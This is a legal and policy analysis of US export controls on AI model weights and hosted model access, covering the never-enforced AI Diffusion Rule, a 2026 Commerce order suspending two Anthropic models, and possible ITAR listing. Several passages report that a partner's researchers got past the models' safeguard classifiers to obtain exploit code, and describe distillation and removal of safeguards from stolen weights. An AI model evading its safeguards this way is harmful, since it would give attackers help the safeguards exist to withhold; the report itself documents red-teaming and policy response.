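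Model weights are harder to control than chips because the sender keeps the original and customs officers don't see the transfer. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the official text of the AI Diffusion Rule, cites this as a reason to control weights strictly. BIS reasoned that a terrorist group with one copy of an advanced model's weights could have permanent access to the model's full abilities. The group could also remove the developer's safeguards, such as refusals to help with weapons, more easily than someone using the model through a website.

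The rule therefore added an entry for weights, ECCN 4E091, to the Commerce Control List. BIS never enforced it, and the November 2026 rule removed it. Its text is still useful because anyone drafting a new control on weights would face the same questions.

### Which weights the entry covered

ECCN 4E091 covered the "parameters" (any values learned in training) of models trained with 10²⁶ or more operations. BIS used computation as a stand-in for a model's abilities because research had found that, for a given architecture, more computation generally produces a better model. Developers also set a computing budget before training, so a company could know by then whether it would need a license to export the result. BIS said it would consider better measures if they appeared.

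The threshold was above the size of the models then in wide use. BIS thought it pointless to control smaller models, because companies already stored their weights around the world and foreign developers offered similar models. Government experts expected the next generation, trained with about 10²⁶ operations, to make it much easier to carry out activities that threaten national security. Grok-3, the first model that Epoch AI estimates was above the threshold, came out a month after the rule.

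The count included later training as well as the main run. A model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and then fine-tuned (adapted with further training) with another 2 × 10²⁵ would have been over the limit. Collecting and curating the training data did not count. That left some doubt about whether developers had to count the computation used to generate training data with another model, which can be large.

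BIS excluded weights that the developer had published. Anyone could also train a published model further and keep the result private without bringing it under the entry, as long as the extra training used no more than 2 × 10²⁵ operations or 25 percent of a benchmark, whichever was higher. The benchmark was the computation needed to train a model as capable as the best published one, so the 25 percent limit applied once the benchmark passed 8 × 10²⁵ operations.

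The same benchmark could raise the threshold for closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private. A closed model was exempt if it was trained with fewer operations than the benchmark. BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to steal weights weaker than those available for free. A company could judge for itself whether its model qualified or ask BIS, and the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy were to provide technical opinions.

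This exemption would have been difficult to apply because officials would have had to decide whose training methods determined how much computation a model "needed". Suppose an efficient developer published a model that took 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train and matched closed models that had taken 3 × 10²⁶. By BIS's reasoning, closed models weaker than the published one should have been free of control. But a benchmark set at the 5 × 10²⁵ operations the developer actually used would have exempted none of them.

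The exemption could also have shortened the time that any one model was controlled. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2025 finding that open-weight models were about three months behind the best models on average. If that gap held and officials compared models by ability, the entry would have covered a typical frontier model for only about three months, until an open-weight model caught up.

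### Exceptions for allied companies

Exporting covered weights to any country required a license, and BIS would have presumed denial for recipients outside the rule's first tier of close allies. License Exception AIA (Artificial Intelligence Authorization) removed the need to apply when the recipient was headquartered in the United States or one of 18 allied countries, such as Japan, Norway and France. The recipient's data center could be almost anywhere except in Macau or a D:5 country. A Japanese company could therefore receive the weights in India without applying for a license, but an Indian company would need one.

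To use the exception, the exporter had to ensure that the recipient met three paragraphs of the security requirements for approved data centers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) describes the full set of requirements as covering ownership, personnel, supply chains and AI-specific cybersecurity, as well as FedRAMP High, the US government's strictest standard for cloud services that hold unclassified federal data. Companies had until January 2026 to comply with the three paragraphs, eight months after the deadline for most of the rule. During those eight months, they could apparently have used the exception without meeting them.

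BIS also exempted employees of American and allied companies from the deemed export rule, so an American laboratory could have let its engineers work with the weights whatever their nationality. Without the exemption, every developer with foreign staff would have needed licenses to let them use the weights, even in its own offices.

The entry also affected companies that rented out chips. Under License Exception AIA, owners of advanced chips in allied countries had to certify that they would not rent companies from outside the allied group enough computing power to train a 4E091 model. BIS told cloud companies to ask such customers whether they planned to export the finished weights. A provider that trained a covered model for the American subsidiary of an Indian company, for example, risked aiding a violation if the subsidiary then sent the weights to its parent. The November 2026 control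 on rented computing power covers only customers from restricted countries, but it applies whether or not they train a model.

### Weights trained outside the United States

A control limited to American-made weights would have given developers a reason to train elsewhere. BIS therefore wrote a foreign direct product rule for weights, section 734.9(l) of the EAR, which extended the control to models trained abroad on controlled chips. This type of rule was written for factories, so BIS treated the data center as the "plant", the chips and servers as its "major components", and the weights as its product.

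If a French developer had trained a model in France with 2 × 10²⁶ operations on Nvidia chips, it would have needed a US license to send the weights to a Polish customer, and BIS would have reviewed the application under a presumption of denial. The developer could not have avoided this requirement by finishing the training on chips outside the EAR, because later fine-tuning did not remove controls from weights already covered.

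*BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), a client alert from the law firm Gibson Dunn, calls the rule's scope "breathtaking". Almost all advanced chips depend on some American technology or software, so few closed models of that size would have been exempt. The firm doubted that BIS could enforce the rule abroad, or that foreign developers would learn of it and accept American authority over their models. A developer that depended on Nvidia would have had a strong reason to accept that authority, because BIS could block its next order of chips. That threat would work less well against a developer that could switch to Chinese chips.

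### Copying one model to a third country

Suppose an American developer trains a closed model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations in Norway. About 87,000 H100s running at 40 percent of their rated speed could do this in 100 days. The developer then wants to copy the weights to a data center in São Paulo so that Brazilian customers get faster answers.

Under the AI Diffusion Rule, the entry would have covered the model, which was over the threshold and unpublished, unless a sufficiently capable open-weight model was available. Although the weights were made outside the United States, the foreign direct product rule would have applied because the Norwegian data center used controlled chips. Copying the weights to Brazil would have been a reexport that required a license or an exception.

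Whether the developer needed a license then depended on who received the copy. Because the company is headquartered in the United States, the exception covered its own data center in São Paulo, as long as the site met the security conditions. Sending the weights to a Brazilian company would have required a license, which BIS would probably have refused.

Holland & Knight reports that in November 2026 BIS removed the entry, the foreign direct product rule for weights and License Exception AIA. The developer now needs no license specific to weights for either copy. Weights made in Norway may not be subject to the EAR unless they contain enough controlled American technology. If the developer had trained the model in Ohio, the weights would be of US origin and subject to the EAR. They would probably count as EAR99, the category for items not on the control list, and could go to most recipients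 in Brazil without a license.

| Who receives the model in São Paulo | AI Diffusion Rule (never enforced) | Since November 19, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The American developer's own data center | Exception, with security conditions | No license specific to weights; new chips need no license if the exporter reports monthly |
| A Brazilian company | License for the weights, presumption of denial | No license specific to weights; case-by-case license for new chips |
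| A Chinese company's subsidiary | License for the weights, presumption of denial | No license specific to weights, though other controls may apply; presumption of denial for the newest chips |
| Brazilian customers who send prompts over the internet | No new restriction | No general rule |

Since the removal, an American developer could apparently sell the Chinese subsidiary the unpublished weights of a frontier model without a license, unless another control applied, such as an Entity List designation. To buy a single Blackwell chip, the same subsidiary would need a license, which BIS would normally refuse. No published rule on weights forbids the sale of the weights, though American developers have commercial reasons not to sell them and BIS could stop a particular sale by letter.

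BIS can act without an ECCN. In June 2026, it informed Anthropic that exporting two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person required a license. A later section covers the dispute over that order, which concerns customers who use a model without receiving its weights.

### Why published weights fall outside the rules

Section 734.7 of the EAR excludes unclassified technology and software that anyone can obtain without restrictions on passing it on. Posting a file on a public website is enough to qualify. When a developer releases an open-weight model this way, someone in Shanghai can download it without a license, however capable the model is. But a developer that approves each applicant or forbids recipients to share the file may not have published the weights in the legal sense.

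Controls on published weights are limited in practice as well as in law. A government can order a developer to take down its own copy, but thousands of users may already have downloaded the file, many of them in countries where the order has no force. A control that begins after publication therefore cannot keep the weights from anyone determined to get them.

BIS chose not to control published weights in 2025 for several reasons. It knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it considered the best open-weight models weaker than the best closed ones. Open weights also let small companies build specialized products, such as translation tools, and let independent researchers study safety and defenses against AI-driven cyberattacks. BIS concluded that "for now" these benefits outweighed the risks, and said the government would keep monitoring them.

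Under the exclusion, a developer with a model above the threshold would have needed a license to send the weights to one vetted customer in Warsaw, but not to publish them online, where anyone, including the Chinese military, could download them. Publication could also have raised the threshold for closed models, allowing competitors to export their weights without a license. A developer that sells access to its model has good commercial reasons not to publish the weights, but one that profits from chips or cloud services may want as many people as possible to use them.

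BIS could change the exclusion, because it is part of a regulation the agency wrote. The exclusion already has an exception under which computer files that a 3D printer or machine tool can use directly to make certain gun parts stay subject to the EAR even after someone posts them online. BIS could add a similar exception for large models and require a license before publication. A developer would probably challenge the rule on free-speech grounds, and the outcome would be uncertain.

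### Where controls can still work

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that export controls can still work, "but only at the right chokepoints". This implies applying controls before or after publication, at steps where a government can still refuse something that a company needs. Existing rules offer several possible chokepoints.

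Export controls would be strongest before release, while the developer still holds the only copies. A license requirement at that stage could stop publication or delay it until officials had tested the model. It would also be the most intrusive option, because it would give the government a veto over what a company may publish. It would bind only developers within reach of American law. If a Chinese company published a model of similar ability a few months later, the American license would have delayed the availability of such a model by only those months.

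Chip controls still matter after a model's weights are released, because a downloaded model needs hardware to run on. China's shortage of advanced chips limits how many customers its companies can serve with any model, whether they trained it or downloaded it. The November control on rented computing power has a similar effect in foreign data centers, since its threshold covers most uses of the chips, with an exception for commercial recommender systems. But these controls work only against large-scale use. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics processors matched frontier performance within a year. A small group that wants help with a cyberattack may need only one such processor, and chip rules are unlikely to stop the group from getting it.

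Governments can also control what a developer does not publish. Even when a model's basic weights are public, BIS could restrict exports of the training code, data or stronger versions that developers often keep private, along with private improvements to the published model. ECCN 4E091 would have covered improvements that exceeded its training allowance if the resulting model was over the threshold. A rule like this would prevent American companies from selling a Chinese company the results of much larger training runs, though the Chinese company could still fine-tune the public weights itself.

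American export law gives the government little control over weights that foreign developers publish. Even the foreign direct product rule for weights exempted them. The United States can make training more expensive for Chinese developers by restricting chips, but it cannot stop a Chinese company from publishing the models it trains. The Chinese government can, and its draft export rules show that it is considering limits on at least the largest models.

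### Whether to control weights again

The best argument for a new control is that weights are a way around the chip rules. A Chinese company that obtained a frontier model's weights would not need tens of thousands of Nvidia chips to train its own. A license requirement would close the lawful route and give BIS a record of where American companies keep their most capable models.

A license requirement would do less against theft, because thieves would ignore it. BIS noted in 2025 that developers already guarded their best closed weights closely. A control could still help by setting security standards for weights stored abroad, where developers might otherwise spend less on protection. The security conditions in License Exception AIA, for example, would have applied to the copies of American models that are probably already in the United Arab Emirates.

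Opponents can argue that the controls would have hurt American companies. BIS acknowledged that developers may need to keep models in foreign data centers to serve customers well, and a presumption of denial would have made it hard to place weights with local partners in most countries. A hospital system in Poland or a bank in India that must keep its data on its own servers could not use the American models still available over the internet, so it might choose an open-weight Chinese model instead.

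The threshold is another weakness. Developers keep learning to get more from the same amount of computation, so models trained with 10²⁶ operations or fewer become more capable each year. The number of models above the threshold is also growing. If Epoch AI's projection of about 30 by the start of 2027 is right, a fixed threshold would by then cover many models well behind the frontier. Gibson Dunn expected BIS to raise it over time. Adjusting it based on the best open-weight model would solve part of this problem, but officials would then have to measure models' abilities, a step that the computation threshold was meant to spare them.

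A narrower control could avoid some of these drawbacks. It could let American companies send weights to their own data centers and to vetted customers in most countries, subject to security standards, and require licenses mainly for companies from restricted countries. This would close the loophole in the São Paulo example without blocking the Brazilian company. It would not cover published weights, so its value would depend on how far the best closed models stay ahead of the best open ones. It would protect little if that lead were three months, and more if it were a year or longer.

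China's draft export rules of October 2026 use the same computation threshold as ECCN 4E091 but add a ranking test. The test would catch an efficiently trained model that falls below the threshold, but a developer cannot know before training how its model will rank.

In the United States, companies and members of the public who want a control on weights can ask for one in comments on the November rule. BIS could also add an entry through another interim rule without first seeking comments, as it did in January 2025.

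## Export controls on using a model over the internet

Most people use a frontier model over the internet, through a website or software connected to the developer's servers. Before June 2026, American developers served foreign users this way without export licenses. That month the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a license before any foreigner used its two newest models, and Anthropic took both offline worldwide for 18 days.

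### The order of June 12

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 only to a small group of organizations that use it to defend computer systems. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that both products share one underlying model, which the company considers better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 had extra safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests that appear to seek help with a cyberattack. Anthropic deliberately set these to block many harmless requests as well.

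On Friday, June 12, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required a license before Anthropic exported or transferred either model "to any destination worldwide or to any ‘foreign person’ wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Broadly, a foreign person is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, so the order covered Anthropic's own engineers on work visas. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026).

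Because the company could not check its users' nationality in real time, it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans in the United States, whom the order did not cover. Its older models stayed available. The shutdown also affected software that other companies had built on the two models. The National Law Review advised those companies to look for sales platforms and coding tools that might still send requests to Fable 5, especially tools that switch automatically to a developer's latest model.

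### Two accounts of the safeguard bypass

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarizes the administration's side, as given by David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. According to Sacks, a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and it refused. Sacks said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold) reports that CNN learned the partner was Amazon. Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power.

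Anthropic agrees that Amazon's researchers got past the safeguards. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the order, described the result as a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. By June 30 the company had added that in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic said its tests found that several less capable models, including competitors', could identify the same vulnerabilities and produce the same demonstration. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company.

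Both accounts could be largely accurate, because a safeguard can fail without giving an attacker anything new. Officials seem to have judged the failure by what the model could do once its safeguards failed, while Anthropic judged it by what the researchers obtained. Most of the public technical detail comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in calling the problem minor. Lutnick's letter did not describe the security concern in detail.

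Earlier disputes with Anthropic made the government's motives harder to judge. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had responded by putting the company on a national security blacklist. Rozenshtein notes reports that officials did not plan similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it. But officials met Anthropic's technical staff almost daily after the order and lifted it once the company had changed its safeguards, which is consistent with a security motive.

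### How the government lifted it

Lutnick relaxed the order on June 26. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his second letter, which removed the license requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organizations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic described the approved organizations as American ones that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. The order still covered Fable 5, the version designed for the public, so for four days Anthropic's foreign employees could lawfully use Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, but not Fable 5.

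On June 30 he withdrew the rest of the order, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 returned to a set of American organizations, and the company continued to discuss wider access with the government. According to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the license requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke these commitments. Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented an Anthropic customer suing over the order, objects that the letter sets no criteria for reimposing the requirement and provides for no hearing or appeal.

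Anthropic also trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. As a result, more harmless programming requests are refused, and Anthropic sends these to an older model. Weakness in the old safeguards had prompted the order, but according to the company, researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

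### What the letter cited

Lutnick cited two legal provisions. One, 15 C.F.R. 744.22, is part of the EAR and lets BIS require a license when it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Freifeld and Shepardson report in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* that Lutnick gave this risk as his reason. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave officials some factual basis for the worry, but it knows of no precedent for using this provision to require licenses for every foreigner in every country. Commerce would have to argue, for example, that a hospital in Norway might pass its access to Russian intelligence. An American customer could do the same, but the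 order did not restrict American customers.

The other provision, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), is part of ECRA and lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. The same section requires an interagency and public notice process before an agency identifies an emerging technology. On June 18, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked Lutnick whether he had followed that process. The 12 questions in the Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) also covered who had evaluated the model, whether other public models had the same capability, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted.

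At the House hearing in July, BIS head Kessler said that no interagency review had taken place and that none was necessary, according to S&P Global (2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review license applications, but Kessler said BIS does not need their formal approval for an is-informed letter. When members asked about a reported call from Amazon's chief executive to the White House, he replied that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. He added that CAISI, not BIS, carries out such assessments.

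Kessler's answer describes how BIS usually treats these letters. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce has regularly used them to restrict sales of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. Skipping a wider review is easier to defend when a letter stops a few shipments than when it affects everyone who uses a product. If the June letter also depended on section 4817, Kessler's answer does not settle whether Commerce met that section's requirements.

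### Whether an answer is an export

Commerce also had to show that using a hosted model involves an export. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, distinguishes three things a control could cover: the model's weights, dangerous answers it produces, and any access to the running model. Lutnick's letter named the models themselves, and Anthropic understood it to cover all access by foreign nationals. The table applies each reading to five people.

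| Person | Any access counts (as Anthropic read the letter) | Only the weights count | Only dangerous answers count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian engineer in San Francisco who works with the weights | Covered | Covered | Covered only for such answers |
| French user in Paris who wants a letter translated | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| French user in Paris who obtains working attack code | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
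| American on a trip to Paris who wants a letter translated | Covered, as an export to France | Not covered | Not covered |
| American in Ohio | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The EAR's own definitions are an obstacle to the broadest reading. For a foreigner inside the United States, the deemed export rule applies only to a "release" of technology or source code. The Harvard Law Review essay points to a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access to technology alone is not one. The test is whether the person learns something about the underlying technology. Someone who asks Fable 5 to translate a letter, for example, learns nothing about how the model works.

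The main obstacle to controlling how people abroad use a model over the internet is BIS's old advice that cloud computing is not an export, which also seemed to let Chinese companies rent chips. Mayer Brown notes that the advice was still on the agency's website in June. The pending Remote Access Security Act suggests that lawmakers thought BIS lacked power over remote access. The November rule on rented chips avoided the problem by requiring licenses for the hardware.

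Mayer Brown also questions whether a model counts as "technology" under the EAR. The EAR defines technology as information required for the development, production or use of an item, and Lutnick's letter did not identify the item that Fable 5 is required for. The definition mentions "models", but the word has been there since at least 1996, when it could not have meant systems like Fable 5.

### Object code and distillation

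The EAR's deemed export rule does not cover object code, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes recover much of the source code from it, slowly and imperfectly. By analogy, the Harvard Law Review essay argues, each use of a hosted model should not count as a release just because users could extract something valuable from the model.

The comparison works best for foreigners in the United States, because sending object code abroad is still an export. However, a user in Paris receives less from Anthropic than a buyer of ordinary software does, because the user gets only text that the program produced and not a copy of the program.

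Commerce could reply that distillation makes a model's answers much more valuable than they look. In distillation, a developer sends another company's model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. The new model gains some of the original's abilities, even though the original's weights never leave their owner's servers. Anthropic has often warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek extract abilities from its models by querying them systematically. If a laboratory in China can copy much of a model through its answers, controlling only the weights leaves a large gap.

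Distillation is a good reason to control access, but this does not show that the current rules already do so. Nor does it justify barring all foreigners, because distillation takes answers in bulk and a French user who wants one letter translated contributes nothing to it. A narrower rule could restrict customers from certain countries or require developers to investigate unusually heavy use. Laboratories could still try to evade it through intermediaries or false accounts, as they could with a ban based on nationality.

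Distillation also weakens controls on where companies train. A developer with limited chips may get further by training on a stronger model's answers than on raw text alone, and it can buy those answers without renting American chips. It still needs its own hardware to train the new model, so the chip rules continue to limit that model's size.

### Controlling particular answers

Rozenshtein suggests that Commerce could instead control some of a model's answers. The EAR's definition of technology covers information needed to develop or use controlled items, which include some tools for cyberattacks. If a model writes working attack code for a foreign user, that answer might be controlled technology. The government would not need to prove that the model had been released, because the user clearly received the answer.

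This theory could justify a rule against specific dangerous answers, but it covers far less than the June order. The Harvard Law Review essay objects that Lutnick's letter did not mention specific answers or say which controlled items they would help anyone build. The answers also did not exist yet, and BIS has said that potential access is not a release. To defend a ban on all foreign use, Commerce would have to argue that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to block controlled answers. The existing dispute over how serious Amazon's finding was would then also become the main legal question.

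Some export lawyers are more sympathetic to the government. Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, calls its case "persuasive". She argues that export law has always covered intangible technology and software, and that if officials feared a dangerous leak, it was prudent to stop access first and examine the technical evidence later. Speed matters because the government cannot take back an attack tool once a foreign user has it. But the need for speed does not establish that the government had the power to stop access, which critics of the order dispute.

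Anthropic might also have argued that the EAR's exclusion for published technology and software covered Fable 5. The Harvard Law Review essay considers this defense plausible because so many people were using the model. A court might have found it awkward, however, because users received only answers, and Anthropic had not published the model unless providing answers counts as transferring it. Commerce's theory implied that it does. On that theory, Anthropic had already transferred Fable 5 to the public, and the department would have had to explain why the exclusion did not apply. The defense would have been weaker for Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use.

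Other laws do not offer an easy alternative. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act gives the president broad authority over foreign transactions, and the Treasury Department already uses it to restrict some cloud services in its sanctions on Russia. But the act protects "informational materials" from control, and a model's answers might qualify. Mayer Brown thinks BIS could instead write technical criteria and list the models it is worried about under ECCN 0Y521, a temporary category for newly controlled items. Every developer would then at least know which models are covered, though a listing would not by itself make access an export.

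### The lawsuit that ended without a ruling

Legion LegalTech, an American legal software company with staff in Canada, sued the government in federal court in Washington on June 23, asking the court to cancel the order. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5, which it had built into its platform, and argued that the order exceeded the government's powers under ECRA. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) reports that Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored international access. The court therefore never decided whether access is an export.

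Anthropic called the order disproportionate but complied and negotiated instead of suing, which got its models back sooner than a lawsuit probably would have. Other developers are likely to make the same choice. The government can also withdraw a letter before a judge decides the case, so courts might not rule on this use of export law for a long time, even if officials repeat it.

### The request to OpenAI

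While Anthropic's models were offline, the White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, according to Quartz (2026). OpenAI planned to start with about 20 partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the government was approving access "customer by customer". He had also discussed the model with Lutnick, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

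OpenAI began the limited release on June 26 and described it as voluntary. According to Fortune (2026), it also said publicly that this kind of government access process should not become the "long-term default". The restrictions ended in early July. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) quotes a White House official who denied that the administration had given OpenAI clearance: "No such permission is required or granted".

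The request kept the model from American customers as well as foreign ones, which an export order cannot do directly. Export law gives the government no authority over an Ohio company's use of a model hosted in Virginia unless foreigners are involved. OpenAI may have agreed partly because it had just seen Anthropic lose two products in an evening. But OpenAI had been discussing the release with officials since before the June 12 order, so fear of a similar letter cannot be the whole explanation.

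### Foreign researchers and the next model

An order restricting access to models can affect training without mentioning it. Anthropic's staff could lawfully keep training new models after June 12, but its foreign employees could no longer use its two newest models. Developers use their latest models to write and check code, run experiments and produce training data for later models. They also study each finished model to decide what to change in the next one. An engineer who cannot use the current model can do much less of this work.

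The order was stricter than the ordinary deemed export rule. Under that rule, sharing technology with a Chinese engineer often requires a license when sharing it with a Canadian colleague does not, but Lutnick's letter treated the two alike. The order also lacked the exemption that the AI Diffusion Rule would have given employees of American and allied companies, though Lutnick added one for Mythos 5 two weeks later.

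Rozenshtein warns that a control on weights could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the flaws that worry the government. He expects a lasting control would also make it hard for American companies to attract the foreign specialists they depend on. Some of those specialists could go to laboratories in London, Toronto or Beijing and work on future models there instead. The 18-day suspension was probably too short to cause much of this, but researchers may consider the chance of another when deciding where to build a career.

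A company that has to exclude foreign users must know who they are, and Anthropic changed its privacy policy during the dispute to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality. The National Law Review warns that the duty could extend to customers whose foreign employees or contractors use a controlled model through internal tools. A bank in New York might then have to check its own programmers' nationality before letting them use an AI assistant.

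Foreign businesses and governments have a similar reason for caution. HSF Kramer asks whether companies outside the United States should rely on American models when an abrupt policy change can cut off access. Some may keep a second supplier or run an open-weight model on their own servers. Governments that can afford it have a stronger reason to fund frontier training at home, and doing so would make American export rules less effective in the long run.

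### What process has followed

On June 2, ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on testing new models. It created a voluntary arrangement in which developers can give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any mandatory licensing. Officials had 60 days to develop a classified process for deciding which models are "covered frontier models". They finished the framework, which tests models' hacking abilities, in early August, according to Stanciuc (2026), *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. The White House had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

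Participation is less voluntary than the order suggests. When a member of Congress asked in July how the government could make the next laboratory cooperate, Kessler said companies now know that BIS has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". If the person close to Anthropic is right that officials approved Fable 5 before its release, participating does not protect a developer. Kessler expected the government to write more rules on model releases.

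One question the case raised is how bad a bypass must be before anyone should act. Anthropic, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, has proposed scoring each bypass on four points: how much it lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. The bypass Amazon reported would score low on the first point if Anthropic's tests are right. Companies can use the scale to decide what to fix first, but it does not bind the government.

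The White House also obtained promises from companies. On September 29, six of them, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for internal controls both during training and after release, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor and a review committee on each company's board. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed at a December 3 meeting with officials to form the internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027.

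A separate group of senior officials, the Super Intelligence Force, is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the beginning of February. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the group's job as coordinating federal policy, so the group could recommend a formal process for releases. An is-informed letter takes effect on receipt, and violations carry criminal penalties. Lutnick has explicitly kept the option of sending Anthropic another one.

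## What a munitions classification would change

The legal doubts about the June order against Anthropic arose partly because the EAR cover goods, software and technology but mostly do not cover services. The State Department's arms rules, ITAR, also cover services. They apply to everything on the US Munitions List (USML), which has 21 categories, including firearms, warships and spacecraft. An item on that list is a "defense article" and falls outside the EAR, so listing frontier models would move jurisdiction over them from the Commerce Department to the State Department.

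### The two regimes compared

| | EAR (Commerce Department) | ITAR (State Department) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | Arms Export Control Act of 1976 |
| Criteria for listing | Civilian goods with military uses, and less sensitive military items, whose export could harm security or foreign policy | Items that give a critical military or intelligence advantage |
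| Services | Mostly not covered | Covers helping foreigners design, make, repair or use a defense article |
| Foreign employees | Depends on the technology and the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence | License normally required; every citizenship the person has held counts |
| Foreign goods with controlled parts | Usually exempt if the controlled share is 25 percent of the value or less | Controlled however small the share |
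| China | Depends on the item; presumption of denial for the newest AI chips | Policy of denial for everything on the list |
| Notice to Congress | None for most individual licenses | Required for large sales, usually 30 days in advance |
| Maximum penalties per violation | Criminal: 20 years in prison and $1 million. Civil: about $375,000 or twice the value of the deal | Criminal: the same. Civil: about $1.27 million or twice the value of the deal |

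A munitions listing would carry the same criminal penalties, so it would matter mainly because more people and more activities would need permission. If a French company built a listed American model into hospital software, it would need the State Department's approval to sell that software in Germany, even if the model were a small part of the product.

A munitions classification would also limit the president's control over chip exports to China. BIS relaxed its policy on the H200 with a regulation. Congress suspended licenses for arms exports to China after the 1989 Tiananmen killings, and the president can generally lift the suspension only by reporting to Congress that this is in the national interest. Trump could still have allowed China to buy a chip on the munitions list, but he would have had to justify the decision to Congress first.

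### AI that is already on the list

The USML already covers some AI that companies built for weapons. Its aircraft category includes flight control systems that let drones swarm, for example by coordinating their targets. The list also covers software directly related to a listed weapon, such as a program that recognizes targets for a missile. The Legal 500's *ITAR Reform In 2026* (2026) explains that suppliers compare an item's characteristics with the entries on the list, then check whether a catch-all covers it as "specially designed" for a listed item.

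Under this test, a general-purpose model does not become a munition just because an army uses it to summarize reports. A version trained to steer a missile could be one, while the original stayed off the list. Civilian use does not take an item off the list either. Mondaq's *Department Of State Proposes Targeted ITAR And USML Decontrols* (2026) gives the State Department's example of a helicopter designed to deliver munitions, which remains controlled even if its owner uses it only to fight fires. If the department listed a frontier model, a copy used by a hospital would also be a defense article.

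There appears to have been no official proposal in 2026 to add frontier models to the USML. The State Department has been moving to narrow the list. Its October 1 proposed rule would remove most radar altimeters and some launchers, and the department asked the public to identify listed items that are in normal commercial use or widely available abroad. Arnold & Porter's *Department Of State Proposes Slate Of Revisions To The ITAR* (2026) notes that the Arms Export Control Act requires periodic reviews to limit the list to items that provide a critical military or intelligence advantage. A general-purpose model sold to millions of people would be an odd addition during such a review, though the department could argue that the most capable models meet the test.

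### One developer under ITAR

Suppose the State Department added the weights of the most capable models, and the technical data needed to build them, to the US Munitions List. Suppose also that a San Francisco developer has researchers from thirty countries, a data center in Norway and customers around the world.

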